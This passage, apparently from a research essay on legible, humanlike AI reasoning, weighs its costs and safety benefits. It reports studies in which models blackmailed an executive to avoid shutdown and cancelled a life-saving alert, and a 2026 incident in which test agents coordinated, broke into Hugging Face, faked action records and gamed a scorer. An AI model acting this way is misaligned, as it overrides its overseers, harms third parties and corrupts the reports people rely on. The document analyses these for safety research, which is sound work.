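Suppose an end-to-end system spends 2p of computation on each question and gets 80% right, while a legible system with the same budget gets 70%. If the legible system gains five percentage points each time its budget doubles, it needs two doublings to catch up, so it would cost 8p per question. In general, if a doubling adds b points, closing a gap of g points multiplies the cost by

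2^(g/b).

If doubling the budget added only two points, closing the same gap would take 32 times the budget. If accuracy had stopped rising, no budget would close it. Because making up a small loss of accuracy can take a much larger budget, researchers should report accuracy at several budgets.

A full comparison also counts delays, human labelling and reviewers' time. If a legible answer costs 6p more but saves a reviewer one minute at £30 an hour, the user is 44p better off. The comparison also includes the accuracy that Anthropic's model lost when it split up questions and the extra computation that OpenAI's smaller, more monitorable models needed.

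### Rewarding steps or results

Early experiments suggested that teaching a model good steps need not reduce its accuracy. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 70 billion weights on school mathematics. One version imitated solutions that people had written, which is close to what Ought proposes. Another learned only from whether its final answers were right. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a vote or a reward model (a second model trained to score solutions) chose among them. Human raters checked the reasoning behind correct answers for mistakes.

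| Training and method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Training on final answers needed less human labelling than imitating human solutions and produced a similar number of wrong answers, but it left more hidden mistakes in the reasoning. The figures for these mistakes are rough, because the 12.4% would be 2.1% if it counted only mistakes that both raters saw, and 22.8% if one rater's objection were enough.

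*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in solutions by a model based on GPT-4. A reward model trained on those labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, more than a reward model trained on final answers. On recent science and mathematics exams, the first scored 72.9% and the second 63.8%. Because the two had been trained on different solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical ones, and feedback on steps again gave better results. The paper calls this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better.

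These results are now mostly of historical interest. Lightman and colleagues used feedback only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not train the model that wrote them with reinforcement learning. Outcome feedback has since had its greatest success in that kind of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on answers a program could check. It outperformed the people selected for comparison on mathematics and programming benchmarks, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

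DeepSeek, which built R1-Zero, also tried process rewards and reported three difficulties. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, and a model in training can easily exploit the reward model that judges the steps. The first problem matters less in Ought's design because people define the steps in advance. The other two remain wherever a step is hard to check.

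### The price of readable text

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. However, reasoning written in one language can still be hard to follow or leave out important information.

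Some illegibility may not improve performance at all. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, R1-Zero and another open model, QwQ, often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment and changed only the company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original experiment, 29.4% of examples scored above 7, but in the repeat none scored above 5. Much of R1's apparent illegibility may therefore have come from how the original host ran the model, in which case R1 didn't need it to perform well.

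Making solutions easy to check has reduced performance much more. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to get school mathematics right. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible, although its answers were still correct. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the judges made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

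The researchers then trained the model against a verifier, a much smaller model that estimates whether a solution is correct. The large model was rewarded in one role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, and in another for wrong solutions that it rated the same way. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest wrong solutions, so old tricks stopped working. People could judge the resulting correct solutions as well as they could before any of this training, but the model's accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training on answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the checkable version and 80% for the one trained on answers alone, which means the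 checkable version made twice as many mistakes.

The loss in performance also seems to depend on how weak the verifier is. When the verifier was as large as the model, performance was strong but legibility was poor. Training became unstable with a verifier about 10,000 times smaller, and both performance and legibility suffered.

Kirchner and colleagues warned that their estimate might be too pessimistic, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and an explanation for readers. Kim and Lee separated these roles by training one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a checkable form without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with the translator, while a model trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they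 noted that the earlier method might do better if the model could reason before writing its proof.

A translator makes reasoning legible with little loss of performance, but claim 1 no longer holds, because the steps people read are not the ones that produced the answer. That is acceptable for a sum, which a reader can check without knowing how the system found it. A translator would not help with the thyroid diagnoses, where an overseer wants to know whether the patient's sex influenced the choice. It could give a sound medical argument for the diagnosis without revealing that influence.

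### What reasoning without text gains

A builder who requires written reasoning also gives up whatever a network could gain by working silently. If the earlier 40-layer network can run its layers three times before answering, it does 120 layers of work on its 100-step calculation. If it instead writes 60 tokens of readable working and then a one-token answer, it does 61 × 40, or 2,440, layers of work, about 20 times as much. In theory, two well-chosen tokens might have been enough to carry the intermediate results, so most of the extra work comes from writing sentences that people can follow.

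*One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) points out that each additional loop also adds computation and delay, even though the number of weights stays the same. The model in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) therefore learns to use fewer loops on easy inputs and more on hard ones.

Comparisons at equal computation have given mixed results. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained small networks that all applied 20 layers per token, some by repeating a block of layers two, four or eight times. The looped networks predicted text less well, and the gap grew with the number of loops. Their perplexity was about 3% to 6% higher with two loops and 9% to 13% higher with eight. A network with 410 million weights that looped four times performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with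 a billion. Looping therefore seems to save memory at the expense of extra computation. On mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, the researchers found no consistent difference.

Other looped designs did better. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested looping in models that revise a whole block of text at a time. On school mathematics, looping raised accuracy by up to 8.5 points over a model of the same size, and matched that model's final accuracy with 43% of the training computation. The looped model also outscored a deeper model that used similar computation per training step, by 2.7 points with eight loops and 3.4 with 16. *LoopFormer* (2026) reports that a looped model was competitive on reasoning tests at equal training computation, although it was trained on about eight billion fewer tokens.

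This evidence suggests that a builder who banned recurrent depth in small models would lose a few points at most. But the experiments compare looped networks with ordinary ones, and both kinds can write out their reasoning, so the results don't show how much performance is lost by requiring text. To measure that, researchers would have to compare a model that reasons silently with one that writes out its reasoning, using the same problems and the same total computation. Korbak and colleagues also suggest studying hybrids that reason partly in text and partly inside the network, which might keep some of the efficiency of silent reasoning while leaving some of the reasoning readable.

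### Whether the cost grows with difficulty

Most of these measurements use school mathematics. If the performance loss is larger on harder tasks, the measurements understate how much a bounded system would lose on the work that matters most to leading developers.

The performance gap between legible and end-to-end systems probably grows with task length, because small differences in reliability compound. An end-to-end system that got each step right 99.99% of the time would finish 1,000 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a legible system that got each step right 99.9% of the time. Taking a vote among several attempts at each step can recover the loss, but only where correct attempts give the same answer.

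The direct evidence is too limited to show whether legible reasoning lowers accuracy more on harder problems. In Lightman and colleagues' exam results, process feedback beat outcome feedback by 17.8 points on calculus but by only 4.1 on contest mathematics, where both methods did worst. There were only 84 contest problems, so the 4.1-point lead amounts to about three problems. Kirchner and colleagues found that training on answers alone reduced legibility most on problems the model could not reliably solve. This suggests that legibility may need more protection on hard problems, but they did not measure whether protecting it there lowers accuracy more.

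A better test would measure, at each level of difficulty, how much more computation a system with legible reasoning needs to match one without that constraint. A system that needs twice the computation at every level may be practical, but one that needs twice as much for school problems and 50 times as much for research problems would be useful mainly for work that is already easy.

### Missing results and missing investment

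Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, called Astra, an end-to-end model, probably the best model he had used. He thought it stood out most in 3D graphics and animation but was also very good at mathematics and programming. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which combines logic puzzles with tests of generalisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Nobody appears to have published comparable results in mathematics for a system confined to humanlike steps.

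AI systems confined to bounded, humanlike reasoning may lag behind others because the confinement hurts performance too much, or because hardly anyone has funded their development. Conjecture, which pursued this approach, had about 20 staff in 2024. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for reinforcement learning, apparently to teach models to operate software. When efforts differ this much in size, a gap in their results is weak evidence about the designs themselves. But the two explanations overlap, since investors may have stayed away because they expected the designs to perform badly.

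Small experiments could help show whether a confined system performs worse because of its design or because less money has been spent on it. Schwethelm and colleagues fitted curves to the results of 116 training runs, whose compute budgets differed by a factor of about 50. They then trained two models with about 20 times their largest earlier budget, and the gap between the looped and ordinary designs stayed within the range they had already measured. Researchers could fit the same kind of curves to a confined system and an end-to-end one. If the confined system needed about three times the computation at every budget, more money could make up the difference. If that multiple kept growing with the budget, the design itself would be the more likely cause. The confined system would need equally careful tuning, because poor tuning can make a design look worse than it is.

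### Who would bear the cost

Many people expect competition to rule out any design that reduces performance. Lightman and colleagues make the milder claim that developers may not use a safety method that reduces performance, because they are under pressure to deploy their most capable model. Conjecture itself calls cognitive emulation a slower path and says other companies are racing.

DeepSeek accepted a small loss in performance to make R1's reasoning more readable, so companies do give up some performance for legibility when customers can see the benefit. They have less incentive to do so when legibility protects other people from rare harm. In the earlier refund example, more legible steps cut the expected loss from 20p to 10p per refund. Suppose legibility costs 4p per refund. A company that bears the whole loss gains 6p by paying for it. If three quarters of the loss falls on customers,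 the company saves only 2.5p and will choose the opaque system, even though the legible one has a lower total cost. A law that made the company bear more than 40% of the losses would reverse that choice.

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), published by the law and policy site Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter argue that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI, and that unmonitorable systems undermine accountability. They begin with incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. If every developer had to keep its systems open to scrutiny, a careful one would no longer lose customers to rivals that saved money by being opaque, so the competitive disadvantage of legible reasoning need not rule it out.

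Existing rules fall well short of this. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) notes that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could comply while running a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The disclosures Davies and Bearman propose would be a modest first step. They specify what developers should reveal about monitorability but not how to measure it, so better tests could replace old ones without a change to the rules.

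Rules bind only the developers they cover, so a rival in another country could keep the advantage unless governments reached an agreement. Inspectors would also need a way to check compliance, which is difficult when architectures are secret. Both problems get worse as legible reasoning gets more expensive, because a developer that could save 90% of its computing bill by cheating has much more reason to cheat than one that could save 5%. Reducing that expense would therefore make regulation easier and less necessary.

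### How large a cost would refute claim 6

How much extra cost is acceptable depends on who is paying. A hospital that pays a researcher £30 to assess a medical study might pay £2 for a legible assessment even if an end-to-end system charged 10p, so a twentyfold cost would not refute claim 6 for that hospital. A company that spends half its revenue on computation could not absorb even a doubling of that cost unless its customers paid more.

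For a laboratory that wants to prove new theorems, accuracy matters more than price. If a confined system stopped improving before it could solve problems that a competing system can solve, claim 6 would fail for that laboratory whatever its budget. The halved improvement in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment would be a serious warning if it persisted on research problems, but nobody has shown that it does.

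A government deciding whether to require legibility would compare all the losses the requirement causes, including useful work that never gets done, with the harm it prevents. Doubling computing costs could be justified for systems that control a power grid but wasteful for ones that suggest recipes. Claim 6 could therefore hold for a rule limited to dangerous uses but not for one covering every AI system.

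## Whether resembling human reasoning makes a system safer

A builder who gives up some performance for humanlike reasoning expects the system to fail in ways people already know how to handle (claim 5) and to have abilities that stop roughly where human abilities do (claim 4). Both claims depend on what human reasoning is like and on whether copying it also copies its limits.

### What people can report about their own reasoning

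People often can't say what influenced a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

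Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice may be judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than remembering how they made it. Their explanations are then right when the true cause is an obvious one. But Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life.

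Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned later. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones, and some cited features that only the rejected face had.

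Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended a different kind of report, in which people think aloud during a task and say whatever is in short-term memory at that moment. Someone who explains a choice afterwards has often lost that information and has to guess. Some questions in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had no answer in memory at all. For example, a participant can't remember why she accepted more electric shocks than people in another group, because she never compared herself with them.

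Reports that people make during a task fit their behaviour much better. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But people thinking aloud leave out steps that have become automatic, and they tend to go quiet when a task takes all their attention. Chess grandmasters, for example, tend not to mention the information that lets them recognise a good move immediately. Conjecture wants a system that plays chess for the same reasons people do, but strong players can't put some of those reasons into words.

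Thinking aloud can also change how people think. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It had no clear effect on anagrams or pattern puzzles. When students reported their thoughts just after solving a problem, they forgot or invented a substantial amount in all four tasks.

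More recent evidence suggests that people can explain some choices well even after making them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic, and then say how much each feature had mattered. On average, these reports correlated at 0.80 with the weights implied by their choices, and at 0.86 in a second study. For choices between films, the correlation was 0.57. Observers who saw all the same choices and were paid for accuracy judged the weights less well than the people who made them. One difference from the stockings study is that these people were deliberately comparing the features, whereas people don't consider position a reason to buy stockings.

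A model writes its chain of thought during the task, much as a person thinks aloud. The comparison is loose, because the model goes on to use the text it writes, and training rewards may have shaped that text. Still, the human evidence shows that copying human reasoning would not by itself make a system's reasoning easy to follow. A builder would have to copy the deliberate, step-by-step kind, and much skilled work relies instead on recognition that experts can't explain.

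### Whether models reason like people

The most ambitious attempt to reproduce human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For participants left out of the training data, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat those specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets.

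Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur's predictions depended on understanding the tasks. In four experiments, they removed the instructions and left only the record of what each participant had seen and chosen. Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models. It also did so when they replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the letter J, though a system that followed the order would have predicted J every time. That test is a little unfair, because the record showed a participant ignoring the order. Centaur did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. But it could evidently predict a lot from patterns in the answers, such as whether a person tends to repeat a choice or switch.

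Other critics said that Centaur lacked human limits because it could recall too many digits and respond faster than any person (Science, 2025). *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the most basic constraints on human thinking do not apply to the model, so simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. This counts against the hope that a system will acquire human limits just by learning to make human choices.

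Similar outputs are weak evidence of similar processes, because very different processes can agree on every case in a test. A loan officer and a table of past decisions might agree on a thousand ordinary applications but disagree about the first applicant paid in a foreign currency, because the officer can reason about exchange rates and the table has no matching entry. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the same objection to inferring human cognition from Centaur's scores. Unfamiliar cases matter most for safety, and people can expect human behaviour in them only if the process is also human.

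Timing gives slightly better evidence about process. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared how long people took over seven kinds of problem with how many tokens reasoning models wrote before answering. The models wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer, both within each kind of problem and between kinds. But almost any method needs more steps for a harder problem. A person and a computer checking numbers for factors will both take longer on the numbers below 100 than on those below 20. The match may also weaken as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it out, as Astra does with competition mathematics.

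### Predicting human text

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so a language model trained to predict human writing need not learn to think as people do, or only about as well. Suppose a web page shows a scrambled code followed by the password that produced it. The author picked a password and ran a standard program to get the code. A model sees the code first, so to predict the password it would have to reverse a calculation that cryptographers designed to be irreversible. Similarly, scientists can copy their results from an instrument, but a model has to predict those results from the description of the experiment.

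The training objective shows why human ability is not a ceiling. If p is the true distribution of text and q is the model's prediction, the average loss is

H(p) + D(p‖q),

where H(p) is the uncertainty that no predictor could remove, and D(p‖q) is the extra loss from predicting imperfectly. Training rewards any reduction in D(p‖q), including reductions that take more skill than the writer had. Yudkowsky concluded that a system trained on a task that differs from being human, and is harder, would be unlikely to end up thinking like a human.

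The best reply came from Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, who agreed that prediction can demand more than human ability but rejected the conclusion about how models think. Human brains also learn partly by predicting their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. What a brain or a network learns depends on its capacity and experience as well as on how hard its task can get. A network that can't reverse the code will learn something easier, such as which passwords are common.

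Kulveit's reply leaves open how humanlike a given model is. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out. The small Claude model that added 36 and 59, for example, had learned to give human answers using an unfamiliar method instead of the human procedure. Yudkowsky's argument stands on claim 4. A model that writes like an average person may have abilities that its ordinary writing doesn't show, and further training could bring them out. Builders therefore can't rely on human training data to keep a system within human limits.

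### Whether humanlike failures are mild

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues published tests with Anthropic in which 16 leading models worked as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent learned from the company's messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him over the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, though nobody had told the models to do this. The models often wrote easy-to-follow reasoning in which they acknowledged that blackmail was unethical and then argued that it was the most effective way to avoid being shut down.

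These failures were humanlike and legible, but serious. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models sometimes cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved an executive trapped in a server room. Explicit instructions against such behavior lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96%, but only to 37%.

The researchers designed the scenarios to leave few harmless options, so the rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary work. The models may also have treated some scenarios as fiction. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. The researchers also had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how many employees would have done the same.

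All 16 were end-to-end models. In an assembled system, the component that reads private messages need not be the one that sends them, and a company could require a person to approve anything unusual. Companies already use such controls against dishonest staff, which gives some support to claim 5. Conjecture also expects that it can leave out most human desires, but the blackmail tests suggest this may be difficult. A model that learned from human writing can act as if it wants to survive even though nobody set out to give it that goal.

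Commenting on the 2023 proposal, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, questioned whether people are good at managing human failures. He wrote that nobody seems to know how to build a corporation whose leaders reliably behave well, and pointed to companies racing to build AI, including some that describe themselves as safety organisations. Another reader replied that food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times, so institutions do improve. But that improvement took many decades, and many people were harmed in the meantime.

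Conjecture argues that human failures are at least familiar. The argument is reasonable for a single system doing one person's job at a person's pace. A bank, for example, knows from long experience how often clerks steal and how much they take before anyone notices, so it can set spending limits and buy insurance.

Experience with human failures is much less useful for predicting how identical copies of an AI system will fail. Suppose each of a bank's 1,000 clerks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing fraud each year. If they act independently, the bank can expect about one fraud a year and will almost never see more than five. If it replaces them with 1,000 copies of one system, and whatever makes one copy commit fraud makes them all do it, the average is still one a year. But most years will have none, and about one year in 1,000 will have 1,000 at the same time. Even if each fraud resembled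 one a clerk might commit, the bank would need controls and reserves for a kind of failure that its human staff never produced.

### Human-level parts in a superhuman system

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) uses philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three ways to exceed human intelligence. A system can think as people do but much faster, combine many ordinary minds into a group that outperforms any existing one, or think better than people do, whatever its speed. Keeping each component's reasoning at a human level addresses only the third.

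The effects of speed and copying multiply. If a component works 50 times as fast as a person and runs in 1,000 copies, the system does 1.2 million hours of human work in a day, or about 600 years of full-time work for one person. If an institution reviewed the system's decisions monthly, as it does its staff's, each review would cover thousands of years of work.

Repetition can also turn a weak ability into a dependable one. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of breaking into a computer on each attempt. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Copies of one model would often fail in the same way, so the real figure would be lower. Still, no single attempt takes more than human skill, and an inspector who tested one component once would probably see the attempt fail.

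If copies of a system share a memory, all of them can immediately use a method that one discovers, whereas a company has to train its staff one at a time. Shared memory also lets a system continue a project for months without forgetting details. Conjecture's test of replacing people with emulations would therefore have to replace them with the whole system, including its memory and its usual number of copies.

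A builder could most easily satisfy Claim 4 by running one copy at human speed, but customers would be least likely to buy that version. Early critics of cognitive emulation pointed out that it would offer little that a company couldn't get by hiring somebody. It might still be cheaper than an employee or do work that nobody wants, but most of the economic reason for building such a system is that it can run faster than a person and in many copies.

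### Limiting a system deliberately

Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose building human limits into a system on purpose, which they call artificial stupidity. Game designers already do something similar when they make a computer-controlled enemy miss its first shot so that the player has a chance to react. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want a general AI that is no more capable than an average person, and they suggest several kinds of limit:

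- Storage of no more than 10 gigabytes, so that the system can't keep its own copy of Wikipedia.
- A working memory that holds only two or three items at a time.
- Delays modelled on human ones. Under Hick's law, the time a person takes to choose rises in proportion to the uncertainty, so with equally likely options each doubling of their number adds the same delay.
- A ban on changing its own code or buying more computing power.
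- Human biases that might make it safer, such as a preference for leaving things as they are.

The storage limit shows how hard it is to turn a fact about people into a limit on a machine. The compressed version of Llama used to build Centaur has 70 billion weights at four bits each, or 35 gigabytes, which exceeds the limit. A network with 20 billion weights would just fit, but networks of that size can answer questions on far more subjects than any one person can. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise a similar problem with limiting calculations per second. The brain may calculate inefficiently, so a better-organised system could do more with fewer calculations.

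Delays are easier to justify because they address speed directly. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* puts the output of human thought at about 10 bits per second. A model writing 100 tokens per second at three bits per token (a perplexity of 8) would produce 300 bits per second. Slowing it to 10 bits per second would mean about one token every 0.3 seconds. However, this would not restrict unwritten reasoning or the number of copies.

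Biases are the least convincing part of the proposal. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest that the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long things will take, would stop a system from successfully planning to seize power. But the same bias might lead the system to start a dangerous plan that a better planner would have rejected as too slow. A bias towards authority could make a system respect widely shared values, or make it obey a fraudster who claims to be the chief executive. Trazzi and Yampolskiy advise builders to add biases cautiously because some lead to irrational behaviour.

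Trazzi and Yampolskiy also argue that a system with human-level intelligence could not talk people into removing its limits, since that would take superhuman persuasion. But ordinary con artists persuade people to hand over passwords and money every day. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge other weaknesses, including that a system so heavily constrained might not be generally intelligent at all.

### What a test of the limit would measure

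A test has to distinguish a system that lacks an ability from one that doesn't show it. Alan Turing imagined a machine that gave wrong answers to sums on purpose so that a questioner would take it for a person. It would do badly on an arithmetic test even though it could do arithmetic perfectly. Testers should measure how much ability an outside team can recover by retraining the system, removing its delays or giving it new tools, and how much effort this takes. If an afternoon of retraining restores superhuman performance, the limit offers little protection against anyone who has access to the weights.

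The test also has to cover the whole system. Suppose a builder promises that a system can do no more in a week than a team of five analysts. Testers could give the same jobs to the system and to several such teams, allowing the system every copy, tool and shared memory that a customer could add. They would compare what each had finished after an hour, a day and a week. Tests of memory span or reaction time could help explain why a limit had failed, but a system could pass them all and still outperform the analysts by running more copies.

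The result of testing whether a system stays within human limits depends on which people the testers choose as the standard. A limit at the level of an average person would exclude most medical and engineering work, while one at the level of the best expert in every field would allow a system that no single person could match. Human ability also changes with people's tools. Arithmetic, for example, became much easier once people could write numbers with place values. Before the test began, the builder would therefore have to specify the people, their tools and the time they were allowed.

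## The record of deployed models

No widely deployed AI system appears to be confined by design to humanlike steps. Conjecture's Tactics platform comes closest, but it sends requests to ordinary language models and puts no limit on how they work out their replies. The evidence from real use therefore comes from end-to-end models that write readable reasoning.

An incident record can show that a kind of failure happens and whether written reasoning helped anyone find it. It can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many failures went unnoticed. Suppose a company reports 12 incidents in a million runs. The true number is 24 if its staff notice half of them and 1,200 if they notice one in a hundred. A company that looks harder will also report more incidents. The record also can't show how a different design would have behaved in the same situation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face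 incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones. Doing so would fill some gaps in the record, but only for failures that somebody noticed.

### What written reasoning revealed about the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant most of its test agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

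OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company and examine about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the agents' full chains of thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

The agents' reasoning suggested that the attack had more to do with how their test was scored than with stealing the answers, which was the most obvious explanation. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring and 89 in finding solutions. Scoring seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%, though the investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. They had already found another way to get the string of characters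 that counted as the answer, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject an answer they had got the wrong way. OpenAI had not installed that check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. Their mistaken belief would have been very hard to discover from their actions alone.

The text also showed that many agents knew they were exceeding their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Clearer instructions might help prevent a repeat by an agent that misunderstood its permissions, but would do little to stop one that understood them and went ahead. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but seldom about hiding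 from people.

These findings depend heavily on other AI agents. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens. Nobody could have read that much unaided in the time available, however legible each page was, so Wijk and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These copies made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One copy reported that an agent had given a malicious change an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

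In one respect the chains of thought were more trustworthy than the record of actions. Agents had faked parts of the action record in at least 96 cases, about 7% of the total, though every fake the investigators found was a small test. The agents wanted to fool the scorer but showed little interest in altering their recorded reasoning. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about their reasoning being scored, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, leaving reasoning ungraded helped preserve the best evidence about the attack.

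### Why readable reasoning did not prevent it

OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system OpenAI had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But by then OpenAI had used its investigation to make a monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the estimate probably overstates how well the monitors available in July would have done. The estimate would also be more informative if it included the number of false alarms the system would have raised over the same period.

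OpenAI also had early signs in late May, when an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, but the agents built another within days of the tests resuming. OpenAI discovered the full extent of the activity only after 19 July, when a security system flagged unusual use of credentials, so the discovery came from the agents' actions rather than their reasoning.

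OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol that it trains or tests with access to tools. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also watching the agents' tools and actions more closely.

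Claim 5 is that existing habits of supervision can catch or contain humanlike failures. The agents failed in some recognisably human ways, such as excusing themselves because others were doing the same. The company also failed in a familiar way, by not passing a warning to the right people. Supervision still failed, partly because events moved so quickly. Less than three days after the first message on the new board, more than 90% of its established users had joined the attack.

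The incident is also evidence about only one configuration of the models. OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. A count of incidents that ignored this difference would be a poor guide to what ordinary users face.

### Many agents acting together

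Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a very long time. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Other agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. A builder who had tested one agent and recorded its limits would have underestimated what hundreds could do, which is a problem for claim 4.

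The agents' failures were also far from independent. The investigators counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them took part. Shared weights may explain some of this, as with the bank's identical clerks, but the agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated another agent's post of "GO" with a six-minute deadline as permission. Some agents did refuse to take part, and some limits held even among the attackers. One agent with a leading role vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a dataset, and the other agent obeyed.

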